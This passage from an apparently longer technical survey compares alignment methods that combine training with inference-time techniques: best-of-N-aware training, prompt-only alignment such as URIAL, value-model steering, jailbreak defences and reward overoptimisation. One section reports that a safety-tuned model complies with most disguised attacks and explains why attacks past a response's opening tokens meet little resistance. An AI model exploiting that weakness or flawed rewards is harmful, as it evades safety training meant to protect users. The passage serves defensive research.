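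Balashankar and colleagues get round this by working with ranks instead of raw scores. Their practical method has three steps:

1. **Calibrate.** For each training prompt, draw K responses from the reference model (100 in their experiments). Replace the score of any new response with its rank u, the share of those K responses that it beats, counting ties as half.
2. **Transform.** Apply a function suited to the inference-time procedure, such as e^(10u) for best-of-4.
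3. **Train.** Run PPO with the transformed reward and the usual KL penalty.

Calibration puts every prompt on the same scale, because the ranks of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward model's raw scores are. The effect of best-of-N depends only on ranks, so if exact repeats are rare, a given transformation has the same win rate and KL divergence for every reference model and reward model. The search for a good transformation can therefore use a toy model whose "responses" are numbers between 0 and 1.

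At the start of training, when the model still equals its reference, R is u^(2N−1), apart from constants. The exponent is 2N−1 because a response at rank u helps only if it beats the other N−1 samples drawn with it and then the reference model's N samples. For N = 1 the reward is the rank itself, and for N = 4 it is u⁷.

| Rank of the response, u | Reward for one sample, u | Reward for best-of-4, u⁷ | e^(10u) as a share of its maximum |
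|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ideal transformation changes as the model moves away from its reference, so Balashankar and colleagues found its final form by repeatedly updating the toy model. The function e^(10u) came close to that ideal for best-of-4, and e^(5u) did for best-of-2. The log-rank reward used in best-of-N distillation has the opposite shape, which suits a model that will give only one response. Best-of-N sampling removes most bad responses, so training for it can concentrate on the best ones.

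The framework also covers worst-of-N, which returns the lowest-scoring response and so models someone who repeats a request until a harmful answer appears.

The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model from Google and compared the method with PPO on raw rewards, IPO, BOND and BoNBoN. Compared with the best of these, the method raised the inference-time win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarising Reddit posts with best-of-4, and by up to 5% on harmlessness with worst-of-4. The gains on helpfulness and summarisation were larger with best-of-32.

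Calibration probably accounts for some of these gains. With the plain rank as the reward and no inference-time procedure, the method already beat the alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness, but only matched them on summarisation. The 8% gain on summarisation is therefore the best evidence that the transformation itself helps.

### Weighting problems by the value of another correct answer

Ousherovitch and Tewari apply a similar idea to tasks with right and wrong answers, under the name compute aligned training. Let p be the probability that a single response is correct. Pass@N counts a failure only when all N responses are wrong, so

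chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The derivative of this expression with respect to p is

weight = N(1 − p)^(N−1)

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats an increase in p as equally important on every problem. Compute aligned training instead multiplies the training signal for each problem by a weight that measures how much a small increase in p improves the final result.

With N = 16, a problem the model solves 5% of the time (p = 0.05) has a weight of 16 × 0.95¹⁵, or about 7.4. A problem it solves half the time (p = 0.5) has a weight of 16 × 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.0005. Sixteen attempts at the second problem will almost never all fail, so there is almost nothing to gain from training on it.

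Supervised fine-tuning needs a different weight, because it maximises the logarithm of the success probability:

supervised weight = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^N)

For N = 16 this is about 0.66 at p = 0.05 and 0.0002 at p = 0.5, and it never exceeds 1. So in supervised training, the method nearly stops training on easy problems without giving difficult ones more weight than usual. This adds almost no computation, because ordinary training already computes the probability of the correct answer.

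To test the supervised version, Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MATH. All models first had two epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, so that their success probabilities were not too close to zero. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct response.

| Trained for | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
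| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8 | 29.6 | 37.9 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| N = 4 | 15.2 | 30.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| N = 16 | 14.5 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| N = 64 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 38.7 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

Training the model for use with 64 samples lowered single-sample accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5% and raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6%. The standard errors are about 1.6 points for single-sample accuracy and 2.2 for pass@64, so the gain is much clearer than the loss.

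The models in this experiment trained on final answers without worked solutions. Many answers in MATH are short numbers or expressions, and a checker with the answer key would count a lucky guess as correct, so a model might raise its pass@64 by spreading its guesses more widely, without reasoning any better.

Majority voting, which returns the most common answer among N samples, is less open to this objection because scattered guesses rarely win a vote. For this test, Ousherovitch and Tewari trained on worked solutions as well. With 16 votes, the best model reached 25.9% accuracy, compared with 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, each with a standard error of about 2 points. With reinforcement learning, accuracy under 16 votes rose from 19.2% to 23.0%. These gains are small relative to the noise.

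Chow and colleagues had earlier derived related weights for reinforcement learning. They also developed methods for supervised fine-tuning and for selection by a learned verifier. Training for best-of-N sampling raised the Gemma model's pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0%, and its pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%. Balashankar and colleagues object that this reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, which makes it unsuitable for alignment, where the model must also keep its abilities on other tasks.

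### Training for more samples than the developer can afford

The obvious way to train for best-of-N is to draw N responses to every training prompt. This becomes expensive when N is large, because training has to cover many prompts, whereas a deployed system might spend 512 samples on one difficult request. Li and colleagues train with a smaller number of samples, m, and estimate what best-of-N would achieve from the highest scores among them. Their tail-extrapolated advantage (TEA) works as follows for each prompt:

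1. Draw m responses and score them with the reward model.
2. Take the top quarter. Record its lowest score r, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ.
3. Predict the average score of best-of-N as μ + cσ, where c depends only on N and on the fraction of responses kept.
4. Work out how each response affects this prediction, and use the result as its training signal.

The constant c comes from the normal distribution. When the method keeps the top quarter, c is about 2.7 for N = 128 and 3.6 for N = 512. Suppose the top 16 of 64 responses have a mean score of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. The predicted score is then 13.4 for best-of-128 and 15.2 for best-of-512, even if none of the 64 responses scored that high.

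The training signal for a response in the top quarter is, apart from a constant factor,

(score − r) + (c ÷ 2σ) × ((score − μ)² − (r − μ)²)

In the same example, with r = 5.6 and N = 128, a response that scores 10 gets a value of about 3, and one that scores 12 gets about 13. A response that scores 8 gets a negative value, which the practical version of the method replaces with zero. Responses outside the top quarter also get zero. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from all the values, as is usual in this kind of training. The squared term gives outstanding responses much more influence than good ones, because a wider spread at the top raises the best-of-N score.

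All of this assumes that the upper half of the scores for each prompt follows a normal distribution. To check this, Li and colleagues plotted the scores between the 80th and 99th percentiles against those of a normal distribution, where a perfect match gives a straight line. The median R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was about 0.98. This is limited support for the assumption, because an exponential tail, which falls off more slowly, would also give an R² of about 0.99 over that range. Best-of-512 also depends mostly on the top 0.2% of scores, which lies outside the range they checked.

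Li and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. They used 512 stored responses per prompt to calculate the direction in which an ideal best-of-128 update would change part of the model. With m = 64, the cosine similarity between TEA's update and the ideal one was 0.76, where 1 means the same direction. For GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with its group's average, the similarity was 0.18. The extrapolation therefore seems good enough for training at N = 128, even if the tail isn't exactly normal.

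The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 1B on instructions from UltraFeedback with m = 64 and c set for N = 128. The table gives average reward-model scores on 250 held-out prompts. Li and colleagues reimplemented the earlier methods for this comparison.

| Training method | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| Best-of-N-aware training (Chow and colleagues) | −1.72 | 8.18 | 12.01 | 13.19 |
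| Compute aligned training | −0.80 | 8.76 | 12.48 | 13.48 |
| GRPO with normalised scores | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

With 128 samples, TEA scored 1.57 points higher than plain GRPO. But GRPO with normalised scores, which divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, gained 0.98 points over plain GRPO without taking best-of-N into account. Most of TEA's advantage could therefore come from a better scale for the training signal. The remaining difference of about 0.6 points is the clearest estimate of what the extrapolation adds.

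Li and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to compare the responses that best-of-128 selected. It rated TEA's responses better than plain GRPO's in 60.8% of comparisons, but better than normalised GRPO's in only 54.4%. The second figure is 136 out of 250, less than one and a half standard errors above an even split.

TEA also beat plain GRPO when m was much smaller than N. Its best-of-512 score was higher by 0.87 with 16 training samples per prompt and by 1.52 with 64. With 128 samples, TEA also improved Qwen3-4B by 3.5 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 1.1 points. The baseline in these comparisons was plain GRPO, so they don't separate the effect of the extrapolation from that of the change of scale either.

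### When the deployed procedure changes

A developer who trains a model for use with 64 samples may later have to use fewer, perhaps because traffic grows or users want quicker answers. In the supervised experiment on MATH, the model trained for N = 64 did worse than the ordinary model with one or four samples and only slightly better with eight. The model trained for N = 16 was a safer choice. With 64 samples, it gained 6.4 points over the ordinary model, compared with 7.8 for the model trained for N = 64. With one sample, it lost 1.3 points rather than 2.3.

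Reinforcement learning doesn't always involve this trade-off. When Chow and colleagues trained Gemma to work with a learned verifier and 32 samples, accuracy improved for every number of samples from 1 to 32, including a rise from 22% to 26% with a single sample. TEA also outperformed GRPO, both with one sample and with hundreds. In *InfAlign*, the transformations e^(5u) and e^(10u) both beat the other training methods at N = 2, 4 and 32, so a transformation chosen for one N still helped at others.

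One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so an objective that encourages variety may lead the model to produce better responses, which it can then learn to give consistently. Ousherovitch and Tewari's experiments with a model that generates protein sequences fit this explanation. In one task, ordinary reinforcement learning settled on a mediocre type of sequence. Training for best-of-8 found a better type and raised the average reward of a single sample from 3.18 to 9.82. In a second task, where ordinary training had done fairly well, training for best-of-8 lowered the single-sample reward from 7.26 to 5.67 but raised the reward with eight samples from 8.31 to 9.40.

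The number of samples that gives the best training signal can differ from the number used at deployment. Li and colleagues kept m at 64, set TEA's constant c for different values of N, and measured the improvement over GRPO with 512 samples. Setting c for N = 128 raised the score by 1.52, while setting it for N = 512 raised it by only 0.46. A larger c gives more influence to a few extreme scores, and 64 samples contain too few of those for a reliable estimate. It is therefore better to tune N in the training formula than to copy it from the deployment plan.

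Changing the procedure itself may matter more than changing N. Suppose the developer trains a model for pass@16 but then uses majority voting. If an answer needs nine of the 16 votes to win, Ousherovitch and Tewari's formulas give these weights for reinforcement learning:

| Chance that one response is correct | Weight for pass@16 | Weight for majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.000003 |
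| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 3.1 |

Pass@16 and majority voting call for nearly opposite training. Training for pass@16 focuses on problems the model rarely solves, since one correct sample out of 16 is enough, while training for majority voting focuses on problems where the correct answer is close to winning the vote. A model trained for pass@16 would therefore have had almost no practice on the problems that determine its accuracy under majority voting.

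### From maths problems to human preferences

Pass@N assumes a checker that always recognises a correct answer. An answer key can do this for a benchmark, but most requests to an assistant don't have one. Even in maths, results are much worse when a learned verifier chooses the answer. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma model produced at least one correct answer among 32 attempts for 60.0% of MATH problems, but the verifier picked a correct one for only 26.8%.

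Chow and colleagues raised best-of-32 accuracy to 30.8% by training the model with the same verifier that would later select its answers. Training with the answer key instead improved best-of-32 substantially less, while training with the verifier did little for pass@32. The choice of selector during training matters because varied responses are useful only if the selector can identify the better ones. For human preferences, the selector is always an imperfect reward model.

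The methods for maths can also shift training to harder problems, because once a model reliably solves a problem within N attempts, another correct answer adds nothing. This effect has no exact counterpart in preference data, where quality is a matter of degree and almost any response could be better. In *InfAlign*, calibration gives every prompt the same range of ranks, so the method shifts effort from ordinary responses to excellent ones within each prompt, not from easy prompts to hard ones.

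The results on UltraFeedback suggest that the maths gains carry over only weakly. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the method of Chow and colleagues scored slightly below GRPO with 128 samples, and compute aligned training scored only 0.33 points above it. Both methods trained with 64 samples per prompt rather than 128, which may have lowered their scores, and Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better. Even so, both scored well below GRPO with normalised scores.

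*InfAlign* offers better evidence on preferences, since it improved on strong alternatives in three preference tasks. But a model scored those results too, in this case a larger PaLM 2 reward model that agreed with human preferences 76% to 78% of the time. It had been trained on the same datasets as the reward model used in training, so both may give high scores to some of the same flawed responses. Human raters would have to compare the selected responses to settle how much of the 3% to 8% improvement is real.

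A fall in single-sample quality can also do more harm in an assistant than on a maths test. The reward for best-of-4 is so steep that the median and worst responses both get almost no reward. Training therefore does little to make bad responses rarer, and only the KL penalty keeps them from becoming more common. A bad response on MATH is a wrong answer, but one from an assistant could be harmful advice that the reward model would normally have filtered out. If a developer turns off best-of-N to save money, or releases the weights to people who never use it, users will see those responses directly. The developer should test the quality of single responses before doing either.

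## Whether training data makes aligned behaviour generalise better

Pan and colleagues call for hybrids because they expect fine-tuning, with its large datasets, to generalise better than training-free methods. But generalising can mean behaving well on new topics and in new kinds of conversation, resisting users who try to trick the model, or pursuing a different objective when the developer wants one. Training data helps with some of these far more than with others.

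### The argument that alignment is mostly style

The superficial alignment hypothesis, as *LIMA* (2023) calls it, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough, and a larger one would add little. The paper's training set had only 1,000 examples, with prompts on many subjects and responses in one consistent style. According to Lin and colleagues, a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them achieved a high win rate against ChatGPT.

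URIAL goes further and trains nothing, using only a system prompt and three examples, 1,011 tokens in total. Lin and colleagues tested it on 200 harmful prompts, and ChatGPT scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B averaged 1.57 with a plain template, 1.97 with ordinary examples and 4.29 with URIAL. Only one of URIAL's three examples deals with a harmful request, from a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money, so the model generalised broadly from a single safety example. Adding five more examples, one of them on safety, raised the score to 4.97, close to the chat model's 5.00, but lowered the scores for helpfulness and the other qualities.

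Lin and colleagues also tried a training-free method that searches 800,000 instruction-response pairs for the ones most similar to each query and puts them in the prompt. Retrieval therefore lets a large dataset influence a model without training. But it averaged 3.72 over all six qualities and only 2.17 for safety, while URIAL averaged 4.33 over the six qualities with three carefully written examples.

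The hypothesis is hard to test because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters rely on three kinds of evidence, which show that a few training examples, a small change to the parameters, or a prompt is enough. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, all three could support the same claim, that a pretrained model needs little extra information to behave like an assistant. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that results like URIAL's show that superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial.

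Even a precise version of the hypothesis would leave open whether aligned behaviour generalises, because the model must also recognise when a disguised request should be refused. That recognition is not a matter of style, even if the wording of the refusal may be.

### URIAL on a standard benchmark

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10 a model's answers to a question and a follow-up. The table compares untuned models using URIAL with their official fine-tuned versions.

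| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher on the first answer for only two of the nine models tested, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which had been in the original URIAL study. On the follow-up, it scored lower for all nine, by up to 4 points. Lin and colleagues had said that URIAL could handle longer conversations, but supported this with a case study rather than scores.

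The gap is wider for newer models mainly because the tuned versions improved. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's first-answer score rose by 1.6 points and URIAL's by 0.1. The tuned model's larger gain may come from better fine-tuning data or from better use of what the newer base model had learned. These comparisons can't separate the two, since Meta and the other developers trained on far more than three examples.

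Part of URIAL's apparent success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. The untuned Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.6 on first answers with these settings and no examples, and 7.0 with URIAL. Random sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 lowered the quality of URIAL's answers, while the tuned model held up under every setting. Hybrids that use best-of-N need randomness to produce different candidates, and fine-tuning seems to make random samples usable in a way that URIAL's three examples do not.

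Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. Removing the system prompt's rules made no clear difference on MT-Bench, but that benchmark does not test safety, where the rules might matter more. Removing the questions and keeping only the answers also made little difference. Mistral scored 6.94 with answers alone and 6.99 with complete examples, which fits the idea that the examples mainly teach style. But pairing the questions with the wrong answers lowered the score to 5.04, and pairing them with answers to unrelated kinds of question lowered it to 4.13, far below the score with no examples. The model therefore copies how the answers relate to the questions as well as their style.

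### The same examples in the prompt and in training

To test fairly whether training generalises better, the same examples should be used for prompting and fine-tuning. Comparing three examples in a prompt with a company's whole training programme is a poor test. Zhao and colleagues used examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality instructions and answers. They put up to as many in the prompt as the models' context windows could hold, and fine-tuned on up to all 4,000.

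On the first answer, fine-tuning had no general advantage over prompting with small amounts of data. The two did about equally well on Mistral-7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best result. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data, but prompting levelled off after 10 to 30 examples and became slightly worse on Llama-3.1-8B beyond 100. Using a longer context window to fit a large dataset into the prompt therefore does not help.

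Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding them at random. Trying 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL, and keeping the one with the best MT-Bench score, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Adding a fifth and sixth example the same way raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. The selection used MT-Bench's own questions, so the measured gain is probably inflated. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark, the win rate rose from 7.3% to 8.6% with the fourth example, then fell to 8.2% with all six.

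Follow-up questions give the clearest support for Pan and colleagues' claim. All the SkillMix examples were single exchanges, so a follow-up was a new kind of task for both methods. With more examples, fine-tuned models got better at follow-ups, and Mistral nearly matched its official tuned version. Prompted models got worse with more examples, and fell below the untuned model given no examples. They apparently learned from the prompt that a conversation consists of one question and one answer, and applied this to longer conversations too.

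A small change to the prompt fixed much of the problem. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's examples to two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding a separate group of three two-exchange examples from SkillMix raised it to 6.71, about a point below the tuned version's 7.73. Mistral gained less. So a developer can use a few examples to cover a new kind of conversation, but only after noticing the problem, which wasn't necessary with training.

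Training does not always generalise more widely, though. Lin and colleagues cite earlier tests in which fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on one instruction dataset lowered its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3, and fine-tuning it on another lowered its score on a set of reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. Such damage depends on the data and the method, since the models trained on their own responses during context distillation lost less than a point on IF-Eval. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, both prompting and fine-tuning did much worse with examples from Evol-Instruct, a larger but lower-quality dataset.

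Fine-tuned models can also fail to draw simple conclusions from their training data. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave models invented facts, either in the prompt or as training data, so that knowledge from pretraining could not help. For example, a model trained on the statement that one made-up animal is heavier than another should be able to answer that the second is lighter. Other questions required combining two facts. Given the same information, models generally drew these inferences more flexibly from the prompt than from training. Fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

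The remedy from Lampinen and colleagues combines prompting with fine-tuning. A model is given the training documents in its prompt and writes out what follows from them, and the developer adds these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model generalises better because its training data includes conclusions it would not have drawn by itself. Deliberative alignment similarly trains a model on reasoning that applies a safety specification to particular requests, as well as on the final answers. Lampinen and colleagues tested facts and logic rather than values, so their results don't show how well either method generalises a rule about behaviour. But they suggest that a developer who fine-tunes on a written rule should include many worked applications of it.

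### Putting the data into a separate model

Alignment data can also train a helper model while the model that writes the responses stays as it is. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, train a value model to estimate how good a response will be from the part written so far. They use about 117,000 prompt-response pairs, covering both safety and helpfulness, and an existing reward model to score them. The value model then steers the served model only at uncertain points:

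1. The served model computes its next-token probabilities.
2. The algorithm measures their entropy, which is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible.
3. If the entropy is below a threshold, the served model continues as usual.
4. If it is above the threshold, the value model scores the ten likeliest tokens, and the algorithm multiplies each one's probability by exp(s × value), where s is the strength of the steering, and rescales the results.

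The best entropy threshold was usually about 1. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 and three have an entropy of 1.10, so steering begins when the model is choosing between roughly three likely tokens.

Training the value model is difficult because the reward model only scores complete responses. An older approach trains every token's value to equal the final reward. If a three-token response has a reward of 6, the targets are 6, 6 and 6, even if the last token made the response worse. Hu and colleagues require only that the values average 6, so the model could learn 9, 7 and 2. Many other values would satisfy this, so they checked whether the model puts low values in the right places. When they inserted a nonsense phrase halfway through a response, the new model's values dropped much more sharply than the older model's.

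Hu and colleagues report that steered Llama-3 base models matched the tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, while steered Qwen3 base models matched or outperformed their tuned versions on most benchmarks. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually worked better than steering all of them. The main judge was the Skywork reward model. To check the results, they also had GPT-4o score responses to 100 prompts each from HEx-PHI, which contains harmful requests, and AlpacaEval, which contains ordinary instructions.

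| Model and benchmark | Judge | Untuned | Untuned, steered | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HEx-PHI | Skywork | −23.34 | 0.95 | 4.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HEx-PHI | GPT-4o | 1.53 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | Skywork | −12.50 | 1.37 | 11.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 3.99 | 6.25 | 7.37 |
| Qwen3-4B, HEx-PHI | Skywork | 3.67 | 15.45 | 17.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, HEx-PHI | GPT-4o | 6.63 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
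| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | Skywork | 2.39 | 11.07 | 10.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 7.17 | 7.69 | 7.62 |

Scores from the second judge, GPT-4o, weaken the claim that steered Llama models are as safe as tuned ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, steering closed 88% of the gap on harmful requests by Skywork's scores. By GPT-4o's scores it closed only 51%, less than the 67% it closed on ordinary instructions. Skywork's scores for the steered models may be too high, because Hu and colleagues started the Llama value models from smaller reward models in the same Skywork family. GPT-4o's scores may reflect more than safety, because its instructions asked for a single score covering harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, so a harmless but incoherent answer would score badly.

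Incoherence was a problem for the Llama models, which, before steering, repeated themselves much more than Qwen3 did and often copied the question. The algorithm can only choose among ten tokens that the base model proposes, so it cannot produce a well-organised answer if none of those tokens leads to one. Coverage limits every reweighting or selection method in this way. Fine-tuning is less restricted in practice, because supervised examples can teach a model to write responses it would otherwise almost never produce.

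Qwen3's success is weaker evidence for doing without alignment data than it seems. When asked how to break into a company's database, the 4-billion-parameter base model refused and described itself as an AI language model programmed by OpenAI. Between 22% and 40% of the Qwen3 base models' answers contained numbered lists, compared with 1% to 10% for Llama. Qwen3's pretraining text probably included chatbot conversations, in which case the models had already learned from alignment data indirectly. It is no longer safe to assume that an untuned model has had no training on examples of assistant behaviour.

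Steering also improved tuned models, though by less. Hu and colleagues expected this, since fine-tuning had already made much of the same change. The value model is a modest addition to a good tuned model, but it may replace much of the fine-tuning for a developer who has only a base model, if that model already writes well.

### Adversarial inputs

HEx-PHI's requests are openly harmful, unlike the disguised requests in adversarial attacks, which Pan and colleagues single out as the case where training-free methods are likely to fail. Their experiment compares four defences on Llama-2-7B-chat, using 456 plain harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 adversarial attacks from SafeEdit. The last column gives the share of 753 harmless TruthfulQA questions that the model refused.

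| Defence | Pan and colleagues' category | AdvBench, safe answers (%) | SafeEdit, safe answers (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.78 | 37.60 | 5.05 |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 94.60 | 54.44 |
| URIAL | Before decoding | 99.34 | 66.60 | 15.94 |
| SCANS | During decoding | 99.34 | 97.80 | 0.80 |
| RA-LLM | After decoding | 100.00 | 98.00 | 36.12 |

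SCANS steers the model's internal activations, and RA-LLM randomly drops parts of the request to see whether the model still accepts it. Out of 500 attacks, they stopped 16 and 17 more than SafeDecoding, and they refused fewer harmless questions. If the claim about generalisation held for training-free methods in general, SafeDecoding should have done best on SafeEdit. Only URIAL's result fits the claim, and Pan and colleagues attribute it to the method's reliance on three examples. Elsewhere in the survey, they rate every kind of method acting during or after decoding as generalising well, so their objection really applies to prompts.

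The categories also wrongly suggest that the table compares two separate families of methods. Llama-2-7B-chat is already fine-tuned, so adding any of these defences makes a hybrid. SafeDecoding, the one method the paper classes as fine-tuning, also acts during decoding, using a specially trained copy of the model to adjust the first few tokens. Only the first row shows fine-tuning by itself, and there the model resisted just 37.6% of attacks.

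In that row, the model refused almost every plain harmful request after alignment training but still complied with most disguised ones. One likely reason is that safety training mainly changes the beginning of a response. Lin and colleagues found that tuned and untuned models differ most in the early tokens, and Hu and colleagues found that the uncertain points in answers to harmful requests cluster there too. An attack that gets the model past its usual opening may therefore meet little further resistance. Inference-time methods closed most of this gap, which is a good argument for hybrids, but it reverses the roles Pan and colleagues gave training and inference-time methods.

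The refusal rates in the last column may be unreliable because Pan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords. A careful answer to a TruthfulQA question may contain an apology or "cannot" without refusing anything, and URIAL's examples encourage this kind of wording. SafeDecoding's high refusal rate could come from a decoding rule that gives too much weight to its copy of the model, which was trained to refuse. Pan and colleagues interpret the rate as damage to the model's knowledge, but a model that declines to answer may still know the answer.

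More importantly, the experiment does not test the claim. To do so, it would need to compare a model fine-tuned on a large and varied set of attacks with training-free defences, using kinds of attack that neither had seen. The experiment used only one model, from 2023, and one method in each category.

### New objectives

Training on a dataset moves a model towards the objective the data was collected for, and adding more of the same data won't move it towards a different one. A developer who wants a more empathetic assistant, for example, can collect new examples and train again, or describe the change in an instruction. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2025) uses an instruction with eight already fine-tuned models and strengthens its effect during decoding.

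Their method first has the model answer normally, and GPT-4.1 scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the user's intent. The method then computes two probabilities for each token, one with the alignment instruction in the prompt and one without, and combines them:

new score = log(with instruction) + k × a × (log(with instruction) − log(without instruction))

This extends the instruction's effect, just as realignment with λ above 1 extends the effect of training. The developer chooses k, and a depends on GPT-4.1's score: it is 0 for a score of 100, 0.46 for 50 and 0.91 for 25, so poor first answers lead to stronger steering. The method also lowers the sampling temperature where the two sets of probabilities differ most.

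Xia and Deng measure wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties give 40%. The table averages the results over the eight models. Aligner, the model that corrects finished answers, was trained on 50,000 examples, some from collections of helpful and harmless answers.

| Quality | Test set | Against the same model alone (%) | Against the same model with Aligner (%) |
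|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | E-Dialogue | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Reasoning | DialogSum | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Honesty | TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Harmlessness | BeaverTails | 13.1 | −0.5 |
| Harmlessness | HarmfulQA | 9.8 | −1.6 |

The gain was largest for empathy, which ordinary alignment data probably covers poorly, and smallest for harmlessness, which it covers well. Aligner's training data helped it match the steered models on harmlessness but helped little on the other objectives. Training data thus seems to help most with the objectives it covers, while an instruction can improve alignment with others without new data.

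The size of these gains is uncertain because the method used GPT-4.1's assessment of the first attempt to adjust its steering, and GPT-4.1 also judged the final answers. The comparisons with the plain model also include whatever effect the instruction would have had without amplification.

On both test sets, the steered answers beat Aligner's on harmlessness for all three Llama-2 chat models, whose developer had trained them for safety. They lost to Aligner's for four of the other five models, by up to 25% for Vicuna-7B. An instruction to be harmless amplifies a tendency the model already has, so it depends on earlier training. Aligner has its own safety training, so it can help a model that has had little.

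## Whether optimising twice makes reward errors worse

Many hybrids optimise for a reward twice. For example, a developer tunes a model with RLHF or DPO, then uses best-of-N sampling on the result. Real reward models give some bad responses high scores, and each round of optimisation makes those responses more likely. With a perfect reward, the only drawback of optimising twice would be the extra computing power. A 2026 review with the same main title as the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that best-of-N works naturally with PPO and DPO models but can exploit a flawed reward model further, especially when N is large.

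### Two tilts make one stronger tilt

If training reaches the RLHF target exactly, it multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β₁), and decoding then multiplies them by exp(r/β₂). The result is the single stronger tilt described earlier, with β = β₁β₂ ÷ (β₁ + β₂). If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.1, the combined β is 0.05. If the reward model then scores one of two equally good responses 0.3 too high, training alone multiplies the odds of that response over the other by e³, or about 20, while training and decoding together multiply them by e⁶, or about 400.

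Best-of-N compounds in the same way, as in the repeated distillation of Sessa and colleagues. If a model reproduces best-of-8 perfectly, applying best-of-16 to it is equivalent to applying best-of-128 to the original model. In practice, training doesn't fully reach its target, so these figures are approximate.

When both steps use the same reward, decoding optimises it further but adds no information, since training with β = 0.05 would have given the same distribution. With two rewards, the exponent becomes r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂, and independent errors partly cancel. Suppose true quality and each reward model's independent, normal noise all have a standard deviation of 1. When a developer selects responses by one model's score, true quality rises by half as much as the score. When the developer uses the average of two models' scores, it rises by two thirds as much as the average. *Reward Model Ensembles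 Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models for a similar purpose. The benefit is smaller when the models are trained on the same comparisons, because they will share many of their errors.

The two steps may also need different kinds of reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

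### Overoptimisation

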